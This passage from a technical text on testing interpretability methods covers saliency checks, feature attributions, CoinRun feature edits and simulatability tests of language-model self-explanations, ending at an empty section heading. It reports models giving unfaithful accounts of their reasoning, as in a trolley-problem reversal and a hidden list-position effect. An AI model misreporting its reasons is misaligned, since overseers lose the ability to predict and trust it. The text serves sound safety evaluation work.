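Testers can also alter the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed running an explanation method on a network that has learned nothing and seeing whether the explanation changes. If it barely changes, it cannot be describing what the trained network learned.

They tried this on image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a large network, with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the output end, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels, so they got more than 95% of their training images right but did no better than chance on new ones.

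The simplest kind of map, the gradient, shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as they should. A popular variant, Guided Backprop, discards negative signals as it works back through the network, which gives much cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers scrambled. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks outlines in an image without a trained network. A network that had learned nothing would therefore have produced the same crisp outline of a bird as a trained one, though someone who saw the outline might well conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

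Integrated gradients, another common method, gave a mixed result. It multiplies the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's own value, so the outline of the bird remains visible even when the sensitivities are random. But when the comparison included signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

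Critics have since found that the check can fail good maps and pass bad ones. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond to it, so their maps can match even if the method works. They designed tasks in which the correct map had to differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object for each, and its maps clearly differed from a random network's. The plain gradient also passed, so the improved check gave no reason to prefer either method.

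Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because the check gives higher scores to maps that become less similar to the originals, and noise isn't similar to any other map. They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when the top layers of a network are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the layers above them can't either, so the grass should stay unmarked. They also tested how well the maps predicted the effect of blurring parts of the image on the network's output. Guided Backprop did better than the plain gradient on this test but worse on the randomization check.

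These are good reasons not to rank methods by this check, and Guided Backprop probably deserves a better reputation than it got in 2018. They are weaker reasons to trust any particular map. If a random network would have produced the same map, the map is not evidence of what the trained network learned, even if it marks the right object. The likelihood ratio introduced earlier is then about 1.

### The same check on newer methods

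*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the check to explanations of many other kinds. It takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The proposed test compares the explanation of the real network with explanations of B scrambled ones:

p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

Here, k is the number of scrambled networks whose explanations score at least as well as the real network's. If none of 20 scrambled networks scores as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

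One experiment used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a given fact from a network's internal activity. Using any layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell whether a film review was positive more accurately than guessing. By the new test, however, no layer did significantly better than 100 scrambled copies of the model. The words themselves carry much of the information, and random layers preserve it. Other findings passed the test. For example, the last layers of a small model called Pythia-160m held more information about where places are in the world than scrambled copies did.

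Results for sparse autoencoders are more worrying, since researchers have used these tools to explain some of the largest language models. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into thousands of features, only a few of them active at once, in the hope that each corresponds to a concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built versions with key parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 when used as probes.

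The partly random versions also did as well on an intervention test, which measures how precisely someone can change a model's answers by editing features (0.73 against 0.72). A successful intervention is therefore not enough by itself, and a tester needs to compare it with the same intervention on features that aren't expected to be meaningful. The other parts of these versions still learned from data, so the result is stronger evidence against the scores than against the trained features. But in a separate experiment on artificial data, where Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them while reproducing about 71% of the variation in the data.

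### What feature attributions cannot settle

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that is both complete and linear.

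A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over a baseline, which is a set of inputs chosen for comparison. In symbols, where f is the model, x the input and φ₁, φ₂ and so on the attributions:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the same attribution it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. Both properties sound desirable, and people often cite them as reasons to trust these methods.

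The trouble is visible with a single feature, where completeness alone fixes the attribution. Suppose x = 1, and suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. Two quite different models then get the same attribution:

| Model | Output at x = 1 | Average output over the baseline | Attribution | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 2x² − x | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +3 |
| f(x) = −0.5x | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

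Close to x, increasing the feature steeply raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, but a user would naturally take −0.5 to mean that it lowers the output in both. The attribution is misleading for the first model because it depends partly on what the model does at baseline values far from x, while the user wants to know what happens close to x.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can always happen when the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, and the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest. For any two ways the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling, there is a model of each kind with exactly the same attribution for that feature. So no rule that uses only the attribution is guaranteed to tell them apart. If a rule is guaranteed to detect falling models 90% of the time, it can't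 be guaranteed to clear rising models more than 10% of the time, and answering "falling" at random 90% of the time gives the same guarantees.

This is a worst-case result, but attributions can also mislead on typical models, which are what most users care about. For models of the form ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and the same baseline as before, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope whenever a lies between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show which direction to change a feature in, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as the plain gradient, sometimes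 did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The theorem does not rule out using these methods on linear models, where they work, or using the plain gradient for small enough changes, where it is reliable. It also does not limit anyone who can run the model, because they can change a feature directly and observe how the output responds.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries this takes if the output never changes faster than the feature does. If a tester wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in a single feature can move the output by more than 1%, their formula shows that five random changes would detect this 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that might matter in combination, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, a detection rate of over 90% takes about 20,000 tries. That is feasible for most networks, but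 the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could test every combination of pixels on a screen. The tester has to choose which ten features to test, and even an unreliable explanation can help with that choice.

### Editing a CoinRun agent

*Understanding RL Vision* is a good example of using attribution to decide what to test. Hilton's team applied integrated gradients, one of the methods covered by the theorem, to a single layer of their CoinRun network, because interpretable features were much harder to find in the other layers. They grouped the results into a few features and labelled each one by looking at the images that activated it most. There was little reason to think this account was faithful on its own, but the researchers then used it to make predictions about an altered network.

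If the agent relied on the "buzzsaw" feature to see buzzsaws, removing that feature should make the agent hit more buzzsaws without affecting its other abilities. The researchers made the same prediction for a feature that seemed to detect enemies moving left. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the layer's activity, so they multiplied the next layer's weights by I − vvᵀ/‖v‖², which removes the effect of activity along v on that next layer. They then ran the original agent and both edited agents on 10,000 levels each.

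| Levels lost to | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaws | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemies moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemies moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes, or others | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit is a control for the other because both damage the same layer in the same way. If any such damage made the agent play worse in general, removing the enemy feature would have increased collisions with buzzsaws, but it did not. The one side effect was an eightfold rise in losses to enemies moving right. The researchers note that enemies can turn round, which may explain some of the rise.

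The explanation was faithful but incomplete. Removing the buzzsaw feature produced only about 39% of the increase in losses that came from making buzzsaws invisible in the game. Repeating the edit raised this share to about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The agent must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the explanation left out.

It may also matter that this agent had trained on a huge variety of levels. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100,000 levels, but only 4% to 53% in agents trained on 100 levels. The agents trained on 100 levels completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, compared with 99% for those trained on 100,000. The researchers warn that their judgements were subjective and that they were not fully blind to which agent was which. If the pattern is real, explanations of this kind are hardest to get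 for the agents that cope worst with new situations.

Neither edit changed the feature that responded to coins. The experiment therefore tested only the explanation of how the agent detected two kinds of hazard. It didn't test whether the agent was trying to reach the coin, and the same agent later surprised people by running past coins that had moved.

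## Testing whether the explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs

An explanation can pass an intervention test and still leave its readers unable to say what the agent will do next, as happened with the CoinRun network. A simulatability test measures how much an explanation helps with such predictions. Most recent tests of this kind concern language models. They have five steps:

1. Give the model an input, and record its answer and its explanation. For example, a language model might read a description of a patient, answer that he has heart disease, and explain why.
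2. Change the input. The new patient might be ten years older and otherwise identical.
3. Show an observer the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, but not the explanation. The observer, who may be a person or another language model, predicts how the model will answer the changed input.
4. Add the explanation and ask for the prediction again.
5. Run the model on the changed input and score both predictions.

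An observer predicts the model's answers, which may differ from the correct ones, on many inputs. The simulatability gain is the observer's accuracy with explanations minus their accuracy without them.

### What observers can predict without an explanation

Without step 3, the explanation would get credit for correct predictions the observer could have made anyway. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne's team found that observers correctly predicted the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Flash 82.4% of the time with explanations and 74.6% of the time without them, a difference of only 7.8 percentage points.

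Observers often do well because they can solve the problem themselves and assume that the model will agree. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked small language models to predict how text classifiers would label film reviews, short biographies and other texts. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test cases, so an observer who always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, observers who saw only the text and the possible labels scored above 70%, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because different models find the same texts confusing.

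Adding explanations changed few of the observers' predictions. In one test with biographies, one explanation method linked the label "dentist" to words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another linked it to "Scholarship" and "Professor". Observers averaged 71.2% with either method, so the test could not distinguish a sensible explanation from a poor one. Explanations helped most when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance".

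When Poché and colleagues replaced labels such as "surgeon" with codes such as "Class 0", observers could no longer rely on the labels' meaning. But a dummy explanation that only linked Class 0 to the word "surgeon" then scored higher than every real method, although it revealed nothing about how the classifier worked. A high score may therefore mean only that the explanation revealed which label each code replaced. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy as a control. Their observers were fairly small models that did not reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations.

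The baseline also limits how much an explanation can add, since an observer who is already right 90% of the time can improve by at most 10 points. Mayne's team therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the normalised gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 is also 9 points, but its normalised gain is 0.90. A score of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

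This score does not measure how predictable the model is. In the first example, the observer is still wrong 21% of the time. In *Self-CTRL* (2026), training a language model to follow its own stated rules raised the accuracy of observers who weren't shown those rules from 73.0% to 78.5%. The model had become easier to predict, but this lowered its normalised gain because the rules had less to add. Anyone concerned with safety would want the more predictable model, so they need to see accuracy with and without the explanation as well as the normalised gain.

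### How the choice of changed inputs affects the result

CoinRun shows how much depends on step 2. An observer who believes the false explanation "it goes for the coin" will always predict that the agent gets the coin. That prediction is right about 59% of the time when coins are placed randomly, but almost always wrong when the test uses only coins well off the agent's usual path.

Mayne's team describe three problems with the changed inputs used in earlier tests of language models. Some tests changed only one thing at a time, which cannot show whether an explanation captures how several factors combine. Some edits produced nonsense, such as a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. Other edits strayed too far from the original question. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation is that the bird weighs two grams and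 the pea one. To predict the model's answer when asked whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer needs to know what weight the model assigns to the bill, which even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first answer would leave out.

Their own test mostly avoids these problems by pairing real records that differ in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. In a follow-up with one model, the normalised gain fell as the records became less alike, so a good score near the tested inputs may not hold under a distribution shift.

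### Explanations that help on average

The main test used 7,000 pairs of questions and covered 18 language models, including several of the best available at the start of 2026. The models had to judge, for instance, whether an employee would soon leave, whether a patient had diabetes, or which group of people a self-driving car should spare. Five language models served as observers.

On average, every model's explanations raised prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%). The smallest model had the lowest normalised gain, but among the leading commercial models, size had no clear link to gain. The subject mattered more than size, with an average normalised gain across all models of 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all of Google's Gemma 3 models made predictions worse.

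Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's behaviour, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne's team replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. They used the top three models in each of five families.

| Model family | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, another model's explanations |
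|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. The difference is statistically reliable but small, since about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model with no access to the first one's workings. Most of the gain probably comes from what capable models have in common, such as similar judgments about which symptoms matter. These similarities help with prediction, but they make a high score only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

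Some of the gain also came from fewer false predictions that a model would switch its answer. When a model kept its answer on the changed input, observers wrongly predicted a switch 17% to 39% of the time without explanations, depending on the observer, and 12% to 20% of the time with them.

Some explanations did much worse than average. All five observers predicted the wrong answer for between 5.8% and 15.1% of a model's explanations. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, though their count includes any cases that the observers would have got wrong without the explanation.

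In one version of the trolley problem, for example, a self-driving car can't stop and must either go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and hit the men. An observer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

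Each model answered each question only once, so one such reversal could be chance. But when the researchers ran two of the smaller models repeatedly, randomness accounted for only a minority of the observers' errors. In the income questions, changes to education were more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading explanation, but changes to race, sex or age were not, so the explanations did not seem to systematically conceal prejudice. The models may be poor at describing how they weigh some of the factors that matter most.

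The model's stated confidence in its answer was one cue to the quality of its explanation. Explanations raised accuracy by 11.9 points when stated confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low. This pattern was consistent for the leading commercial models but not for smaller ones.

### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth, in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), tested people as well as language models. They used yes/no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and changed each in seven ways. Some changes swapped a word for a near-synonym or turned "all" into "some". Others added a relevant fact or altered an assumption behind the question. In three versions, a language model wrote a new question.

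The 28 participants saw a question and a "robot's" answer (in fact GPT-4's), then predicted how the robot would answer a changed version of the question. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, a normalised gain of about 5%. With about 700 predictions in each condition, that is roughly 14 more correct predictions, which may be due to chance. But participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, so judging the explanations by confidence would have greatly overstated their usefulness.

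The participants' notes suggest when an explanation helps. One participant read an explanation that mentioned a programme giving eligible pupils free or cheap school lunches, and used this to work out how the robot would answer a question about whether "few" students were guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled participants. One abandoned a correct prediction after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, which convinced them that the robot would call police work dangerous.

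Language models gained much more from the explanations. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker of two model judges and 15 for the stronger. Part of this gain may come from more guessing, since the judges first decided whether they had enough information to make a prediction. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Testing an explanation on models is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the people who will rely on it.

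### Explaining odd behaviour in real conversations

These tests began with questions that researchers had chosen. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for behaviour that nobody had arranged. Their system, CHIVE, finds odd behaviour in a language model and then edits the prompt to test what caused it:

1. The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
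2. An investigator, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. For each edit it collects 30 new answers, and another model counts how many still show the behaviour.
4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down, and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made it in only 1 of 30.

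Further edits narrowed down the cause. With only one of the two names replaced, Gemma was wrong in 7% to 17% of answers, so the mistake occurred reliably only when both names were present. The names "upper" and "lower" produced the mistake 57% of the time. Showing the function without the rest of the program left the mistake just as common, which ruled out the surrounding code. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter did reduced the error rate only to 73%. The explanation that names suggesting a range misled Gemma is well supported because it rests on interventions. Such an investigation costs one or two dollars.

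Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test other explanations. An observer read the conversation and a description of an edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15.

Some observers could also consult one of three tools that read the model's internal activity. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activity at a chosen word. A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features and their labels. Each score in the table is the probability that an observer gives a higher estimate to a random "yes" item than to a random "no" item, so guessing would score 0.5.

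| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model under study, with or without written reasoning. This result is more credible because members of the team had helped develop two of the tools. They also tried hard to make the tools work, even leaving an AI agent running overnight to look for better prompts and settings.

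The tools' output often mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder clearly stated the causal link in only 3 of the 479 items where the edit mattered. Its output did change Opus's predictions, mostly towards predicting that edits would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that did not, so these changes roughly cancelled out.

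In one failure, a user made a request about the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions contained many phrases about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the observer concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default didn't matter. Without the autoencoder's descriptions, the observer had leaned towards the right answer.

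This test has limits. The tools could read internal activity but not change it, because changing it would have come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how high an observer could score without running the edits. Similar tools have helped investigators find faults planted by narrow training, but such training tends to leave conspicuous traces inside a model.

### Training models to explain themselves

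Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train a small and a large Qwen model to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting new cases, reaching about the level of Opus 4.8. The researchers then trained the small Qwen model and a Llama model on the same data about one of the two. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. This result doesn't support the idea that models have special knowledge of themselves, although the test differs from the one in which Mayne's team found a small advantage in self-prediction.

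Training the models to write full explanations gave mixed results. In one test, the model answered questions containing planted hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and then explained its answers. Training made the large model better at citing the hint only when it had changed the answer (accuracy rose from 59% to 68%), but the small model did not improve. For odd behaviour from real conversations, the untrained models' explanations did not help observers. Training made the explanations useful to weak observers but harmful to strong ones, because they now contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

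Written reasoning could be just as misleading. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, a small Qwen model always included *Phineas and Ferb*, and in its reasoning it attributed this to the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. Popularity was a plausible reason, but position mattered more, and the model left it out, just as the shoppers never mentioned the position of the stockings.

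### Why the studies disagree

Some kinds of explanation help an observer predict a model's answers much more than others. Hong and Roth compared several kinds on one task in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026). Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and another model, the observer, predicted how each would answer a second question about the same passage. Reasoning written before the answer raised the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, but reasons given afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word added almost nothing.

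Much of this information was about the passage, not the model. Llama 3's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points for predictions about Llama 3 and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions about the other two models, so about three quarters of the gain was not specific to Llama 3. This may be why Mayne's team found the opposite order for Qwen models, whose short final explanations were more useful than their long reasoning. The records in that study had only about a dozen features, so the reasoning could add less information about the task.

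| Explanation | Task of the explained model | Observer | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own reasons (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*) | Judgements about short records, and moral dilemmas | Five language models | +4 to +11 points |
| The model's own reasons (Hong and Roth, January) | General-knowledge questions | 28 people | +2 points |
| The model's own reasons (Hong and Roth, January) | General-knowledge questions | Two language models | About +15 and +30 points |
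| Reasoning before the answer (Hong and Roth, June) | Questions about a passage | One language model | +18 to +24 points |
| Reasons after the answer (Hong and Roth, June) | Questions about a passage | One language model | +3 to +4 points |
| The untrained model's own reasons (Karvonen and colleagues) | Odd behaviour in real conversations | Five language models | None |
| Readings of internal activity (Karvonen and colleagues) | Odd behaviour in real conversations | Three language models | None, or worse |

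Stronger observers also have less to gain. In the tests by Mayne's team, the two best observers improved by about 5 points and the other three by 11 or 12. The observers in the test of internal tools were stronger still. But their strength can't fully explain why the tools failed, since scores of about 0.81 left plenty of room for improvement. In the version with written reasoning, the tools did not help even on items where the observer was unsure.

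How well an explanation predicts behaviour probably depends most on the task. A model that judges patients from a dozen listed features is likely to treat similar patients similarly, so an explanation that names the important features will often apply to the next patient too. CHIVE selects behaviour because it is unexpected, which makes the obvious explanation more likely to be wrong. Someone checking routine decisions about loans or patients can expect explanations to help somewhat. Safety reviewers usually worry about behaviour that nobody expected, so the CHIVE results are a better guide for them.

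### Average gains and rare harmful acts

Even a large gain in predictive accuracy may tell us nothing about rare harm. Suppose a language model that manages a company's files deletes something important in 1 of every 10,000 tasks. An observer who always predicts that it won't is right 99.99% of the time without any explanation. A test with 7,000 randomly chosen tasks has about an even chance of including no such deletion. If it includes none, an explanation that leaves out the problem can score as well as one that describes it.

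CHIVE excludes such cases. It investigates only behaviour that appears in at least 30% of answers to a prompt, because 30 answers are too few to measure anything much rarer. To observe even three deletions at a rate of 1 in 10,000, an investigator would need about 30,000 answers before making any edits. Mayne's team acknowledge that their measure is also an average and may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. They add that their models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and that nobody knows how the results would carry over to a model that did.

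A better test for safety would include many harmful cases, much as Poché and colleagues recommend over-sampling a classifier's mistakes. Testers could take 100 inputs on which the model does harm and 100 similar ones on which it does not. If observers predicted 20 of the harmful acts without explanations and 70 with them, and raised no more false alarms, the explanations would be valuable evidence about that kind of harm. Finding 100 harmful inputs is difficult for a model that its developers believe to be safe. Testers may have to use an older version with a known fault or plant a fault, and then argue that the explanations would reveal an unknown fault equally well.

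## How far a tested explanation can be trusted in unfamiliar situations

Intervention tests and simulatability tests both use inputs that somebody chose. A safety claim usually covers other situations too, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how well the explanation will still match the agent under a distribution shift.

### What agreement in testing guarantees

Suppose an explanation is precise enough to use as a predictor, like a decision tree that imitates a heating controller. Its fidelity score is the share of cases in which it gives the same action as the agent. If the two disagree on a fraction ε of tested cases, and no case becomes more than k times as common in use as it was in testing, then:

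disagreement in use ≤ k × ε

If an explanation and the agent disagree on a fraction ε of the tests, and each of those cases is at most k times as common in use as it was in testing, then together those cases make up at most kε of the cases in use. With 1% disagreement and k = 30, the limit is 30%.

The worst case can happen. For example, the tree might differ from the controller only during hard frosts, which made up 1% of the test hours, and so have a fidelity score of 99%. If someone then installs the controller in a mountain village where 30% of hours are that cold, the tree will be wrong 30% of the time.

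A fidelity score alone gives no stronger guarantee against harm than counting the harmful cases in the same tests. If everything the explanation describes is harmless, the agent can do harm only where it departs from the explanation, so it will do harm in at most kε of cases in use. Counting harmful cases directly gives a limit of kh, where h is the fraction of tests in which the agent did harm. Every harmful case is also a departure from the explanation, so h can't be larger than ε. An explanation adds to this guarantee only if there is a reason, beyond its success in testing, to expect it to hold elsewhere.

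There is no bound when wholly new situations can occur, because the ratio of their frequency in use to their frequency in testing is infinite. Levels with a moved coin were new to the CoinRun agent in this way. Langosco's team also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese within a five-by-five block in the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that when the cheese was elsewhere, this agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The explanations that it seeks the cheese and that it heads for the top right both fit the training mazes, but each mispredicts what the agent does in some of the new ones.

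### Rare failures

Nobody knows ε exactly, even for the kind of situation tested. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper bound already used for clean test records. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be 1 in 1,000.

A shift also multiplies this bound by k, to 3k/n. With k = 30, the same 3,000 trials give a bound of 30,000 failures per million. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean trials without a shift and 90 million with k = 30.

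These figures also assume that the trials are independent. Three thousand consecutive decisions by a heating controller on one mild afternoon are nearly the same trial repeated. Small rates add up when an agent makes many decisions per task. If each decision independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing from the agent's explanation, about 10% of tasks with 100 decisions will include at least one departure.

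### A theorem about harmful shifts

The kε bound gives the most damage that a shift can do. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a result in the other direction, about how much damage a badly chosen shift is sure to do. It uses these symbols:

- f_W is the "ground-truth model", which captures the true relationship between features and outcomes, and f_E is the model obtained by predicting from the explanation.
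- L(f, P) is the average loss of a model f on cases drawn from a distribution P. The loss on each case is a penalty for error between 0 and some maximum B.
- ε₀ is a small positive number. On the training distribution P, the average losses of f_E and f_W differ by at most this much.
- A is a set of cases on which the explanation is systematically wrong. Within A, the average loss of f_E exceeds that of f_W by at least δ, which is greater than zero.
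- λ is a number above 0 and up to 1. The shifted distribution P̃ draws a fraction λ of its cases from A and the rest from P as before.

The theorem then says:

L(f_E, P̃) − L(f_W, P̃) ≥ λδ − ε₀

If λ = 0.2, δ = 0.5 and ε₀ = 0.01, the fifth of cases drawn specially from A adds at least 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the explanation's excess loss. On the rest, the explanation could do slightly better than the true model, but this offsets at most 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. The excess loss is therefore at least 0.092; the theorem's simpler formula gives a slightly lower bound of 0.09. In training, the explanation's loss differed from the true model's by at most 0.01.

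The algebra is sound, but the theorem assumes that A exists. Li argues that any explanation simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. That is often true of the explanations people use, but not of all explanations, because a short program can give the same output on every input as a long one with redundant parts.

Li uses "fidelity" to mean closeness to the true patterns in the data, so an explanation could have high fidelity and still be wrong about what drives a particular network. The theorem is also not about agents, though the same algebra works if the agent replaces f_W and each disagreement counts as a loss of 1. Li does not make this adaptation.

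Li calls the shift modest, but it may not seem so to whoever runs the system. If the explanation never does better than the true model outside A, A makes up at most 2% of training cases in this example (0.01 ÷ 0.5), and the shift would raise that to about 22%. The theorem doesn't give the probability of such a shift, and it covers only changes in how common known situations are.

Li's remedy is to combine many explanations that predict about equally well. This may well improve average accuracy. But the combined explanation is itself a predictor, so the theorem also applies to it if it is systematically wrong on any set of cases.

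### Explanations that matched in testing and then diverged

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, looked for this kind of failure in Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small Transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the most recent one that is still open. The networks did this almost perfectly on new arrangements of brackets, but were right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

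A Transformer uses a process called attention to look up earlier parts of its input. Researchers often explain attention by simplifying it. They may keep only the few dimensions along which the network's activity varies most, or sort the activity into clusters and treat everything in a cluster as identical. Friedman's team tried both simplifications and compared each simplified network's answers with the original's.

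The simplified network kept only four dimensions, and it gave the same answer as the original almost 100% of the time on arrangements from training. On new arrangements it often gave a different answer, although the original still got nearly all of them right. Anyone using the simplified network to predict the original's performance on new arrangements would have expected it to be much worse than it was.

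Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, making the network look more capable than it was. It made the network attend only to the position it already attended to most. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

Misjudging an agent's abilities in either direction matters for safety. A reviewer who overestimates the agent will rely on abilities it doesn't have. One who underestimates it may assume it will be helpless in a new setting and leave out safeguards against what it can do there.

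Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplifications failed because they discarded finer distinctions that the network needed for new cases. These distinctions were lost because they accounted for less of the variation than the main dimensions, which recorded coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. The coarse facts were enough for the familiar cases. Including examples of the new cases when fitting the simplification might reduce the problem, but only if one knows what those cases will be.

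In networks trained to complete Java code, simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but about as often on more deeply nested Java. The gap between Java and the other languages was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying one component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and 61% in the unfamiliar languages. All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would make the gap larger.

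### Repairing explanations after a shift

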